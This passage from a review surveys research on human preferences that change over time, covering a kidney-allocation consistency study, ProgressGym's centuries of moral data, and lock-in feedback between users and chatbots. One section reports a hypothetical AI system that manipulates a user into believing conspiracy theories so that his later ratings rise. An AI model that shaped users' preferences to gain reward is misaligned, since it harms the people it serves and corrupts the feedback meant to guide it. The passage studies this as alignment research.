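Discounting by date also weakens old judgments that are still valid. *PEARL* (2026) deals with cases where only some preferences change. One of its tests reversed the preferences of 75% of simulated users over three rounds of training and then held them fixed. The paper's method explored more while preferences were changing, and by the tenth round it scored 3.6 points higher than a method that always chose the option that looked best. The test assumes that preferences eventually settle, as Son and colleagues'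 guarantee does.

### The same people, asked again

Real preferences are less consistent than simulated ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

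On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so least when almost every fact favoured the same patient and most when the facts favoured different patients. People who took more facts into account also changed their answers more often. The researchers conclude that the changes are not purely random, since they depend on how hard a question is and how a person thinks about it.

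Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), so most of the inconsistency does not seem to be steady movement in one direction. Each session included every repeated question twice, which makes it possible to check this. If people contradict themselves as often within an hour as they do across two weeks, little of the inconsistency comes from the passage of time.

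The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 0.16 higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. The gap was 0.05 for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model made more errors for all groups.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, because if someone chooses patient A 85% of the time when asked the same question, no model can predict more than 85% of those answers. Better evidence that preferences changed comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. For the least stable people, the error rate rose significantly with time in three of four such tests.

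### Considered changes and inconsistent answers

A rater's answers may change because the rater has thought harder about the question or is tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Son and colleagues treat such changes as information about what people now want. Either approach can be right, but a developer who uses the wrong one will erase a real change or train a model on mistakes.

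A small example shows how date weighting handles the two cases. Suppose two people answer the same question in ten sessions. One chooses A five times and then B five times. The other alternates between A and B, ending with B. Equal weights give both people an even split. With a half-life of two sessions, B gets 85% of the first person's weight, which seems right. B gets 59% of the second person's weight, but A would have got 59% if the study had stopped one session earlier, so this apparent preference is an artifact of when the study ended.

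Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. In the kidney study, people with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and the recorded choices look the same under both. People may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a model should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones.

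Keswani and colleagues suggest giving old answers less weight when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate noisy labels when it is not. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices to distinguish the two cases. A simple way to do this would be to show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. They could then explain why they changed their mind, or correct an answer they gave because they misread the question.

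*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a chatbot keeps up with a user's changing preferences over six months of generated conversations. When a preference changes, one conversation describes the life event that caused the change, and the test includes the old preference among the wrong answers. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles a narrower problem, in which a person scores a program's behaviour in real time and gradually becomes stricter or more lenient. It compares only scores given within about five seconds of each other, so a slow shift in the person's standard cancels out. This would not help if the person came to prefer different behaviour.

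### Preferences that a model changes

A model can also cause the changes it later learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one at minus 100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at plus 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans over more than two steps of interaction.

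Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the system would keep showing them to him and might prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's past, present and future preferences should count. Each rule either rewards the system for influencing people in undesirable ways or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

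They also point out that one can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. The same numbers could apply to someone who dislikes exercise and learns to enjoy it, a change most people would welcome. Kidney choices raise the same problem, because a record of what people preferred and when doesn't show how they came to prefer it.

By 2026, many raters had used chatbots for years, and some of their preferences may come from the chatbots. This weakens the case for simply trusting the newest ratings. Discounting older ratings with a short half-life gives those preferences the most weight, much as it would favour outdated Go code that agents wrote recently.

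### Nine centuries of moral views

A model might instead learn which way people's views are moving. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to morality. They argue that training on today's judgments could entrench today's moral errors. People eventually corrected some grave errors of the past, such as the acceptance of slavery, but AI systems could slow the next correction because they learn present values and then influence huge numbers of users as assistants, teachers and writers. Qiu and colleagues therefore want models to learn how moral views change and to anticipate future changes.

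The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, mostly books, legal documents and early printed works in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on that century's text. These models stand in for the people of their time. To measure a model's values, the researchers gave it about 5,100 moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, such as how strongly it favours loyalty to a group. They then compared models by the cosine similarity of these numbers, which is 1 when two sets have the same proportions.

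*ProgressGym* sets three tasks for an AI system that moves through the centuries and learns from each century's model in turn:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
- Predict: match the current and later centuries, with more credit for later ones.
- Coevolve: influence the simulated people, whose values should end up close to those of later centuries.

In the third task, the researchers train the simulated people partly on the next century's answers and partly on the AI system's own answers, so a system that keeps old values can slow the people's shift to newer ones.

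The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternatives train it on preferences projected one or two centuries ahead. For every question, the researchers record which of two answers each century's model prefers, as +1 or −1, and extrapolate from that sequence. The table gives the results with DPO. For the first two tasks, it uses the versions that build on the previous century's system.

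| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn each century's values | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than learning the current century's values on the task designed to favor it. It did better only in the third task, where the simplest method scored 38.6 with a separate reward model instead of DPO. In the first two tasks, second-order extrapolation was the best method that used a separate reward model, but its scores of 6.75 and 29.5 were below the best DPO results. Some other runs with a separate reward model scored close to zero, usually because repeated training had damaged the system's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

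The arithmetic of extrapolation helps explain why it gained so little. A straight line through the last two labels can never reverse the current one. If the labels were −1 and then +1, the line gives +3 for the next century, and if they were +1 and +1, it gives +1. The method therefore gives recent changes more weight but never predicts a new one. A curve through the last three labels can predict a reversal, but not a sensible one. For the labels −1, +1, +1, it gives −5 two centuries later, which means that people will strongly return to a view they had abandoned. (The paper states its rule in two ways that differ by one order, so the second-order method may be either the line or the curve.)

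The models also reflect historical values only to a limited extent, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be God's appointee, which reads like a modern encyclopaedia. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and further training on old books doesn't remove its influence, as Fittschen and colleagues found with police towing. Qiu and colleagues also used another language model to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English, which may have modernised some of the content. The mix of sources changes from century to century, so an apparent change in values could partly reflect a shift from religious books to court opinions.

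### Whether later views are better

Even with perfect models and accurate forecasts, a system would need a reason to adopt the values it predicted for the next century. *ProgressGym* says it takes no position in advance on the direction of moral progress, but two of its three scores reward closeness to later centuries. A system that reached the final century's values early would get the highest possible score, whatever those values were.

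Qiu's proposal for funding further work, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, states more explicitly that human values have undergone "huge, continual progress over the past millennium". Many people would agree that values progressed over the whole period, but it is less plausible that they did so in every part of it. The Atlantic slave trade grew for much of the three centuries before abolition, so a system that anticipated the values of slave-trading countries during that time could have become more accepting of slavery. Tight glucose control also gained acceptance, over a much shorter time, before a trial showed that it was a mistake.

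The impression of steady progress also comes partly from judging the past by present standards. If moral views wandered at random from century to century, the 19th century would still tend to resemble the 21st more than the 15th did, because fewer random steps separate them. Observers in any century who judged the past by their own standards would see a long improvement leading up to their time, so a trend towards current values is not evidence that those values are better.

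Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a related argument about where values come from, using the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, the same reasoning applies to morality, because natural selection shaped people's values and favours survival and reproduction whether or not the resulting values are correct.

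Dale and Saad write about evolution, but the reasoning extends to historical change. If moral views shift because of wealth, war, new technology or the influence of chatbots, the shift alone gives little reason to think the new views are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are highly controversial, and they distinguish arguments that target all values from those that target particular ones. The narrower kind seems more useful here because it leads us to ask what caused each change. Views that changed because people learned new facts or found a contradiction in their beliefs have a better claim to being right than views that changed because a habit spread.

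An extrapolating model can't draw this distinction, because its only input is the sequence of answers. Qiu and colleagues recognise that extrapolation is also limited to extending existing moral ideas, whereas new ideas seem to have driven much of past progress. They suggest that AI systems could also help with moral reasoning. In the funding proposal, Qiu adds that a system might ask users Socratic questions to prompt their own thinking. Either approach would at least involve examining reasons, though a persuasive system could also lead people to the conclusions its training favours.

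### Locking in present views

The case against entrenching present values needs only the claim that some present views are mistaken and that people could still discover this, which is weaker than the claim that later values are better. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, comes close to this argument. Its theory concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value, so it can define error without reference to the future.

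In their model, each person repeatedly measures the quantity with some random error and reports a belief to an AI system. The system combines all the reports and tells everyone the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements again and again. If there are N participants including the AI system, the probability that their beliefs settle on the true value is zero whenever

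(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the system trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the system, where 1 means taking a stated confidence at face value. With 100 people and one system, trust only slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough for the repeated counting to make confidence grow exponentially. Each new measurement adds only a fixed amount of information, so early errors become impossible to correct.

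The theorem shows how a group could lock in a mistake, but its conditions are strict. Nobody in the model ever notices the double counting. Trust also stays the same however large the group becomes, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. People and AI systems can also check facts outside the loop.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI authority that could see everyone's views. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations. The instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result mainly illustrates the theory.

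For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, which fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the idea that models repeat users' own views back to them. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures changed in the same direction, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

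These results are weak evidence of a feedback loop, because a new version might attract different tasks or handle them differently, and people can discuss a narrower range of topics without coming to believe anything false. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others. Such an experiment could also give people new evidence against a view they share with the chatbot and measure how readily they change their minds. This would test for lock-in more directly than counting concepts does.
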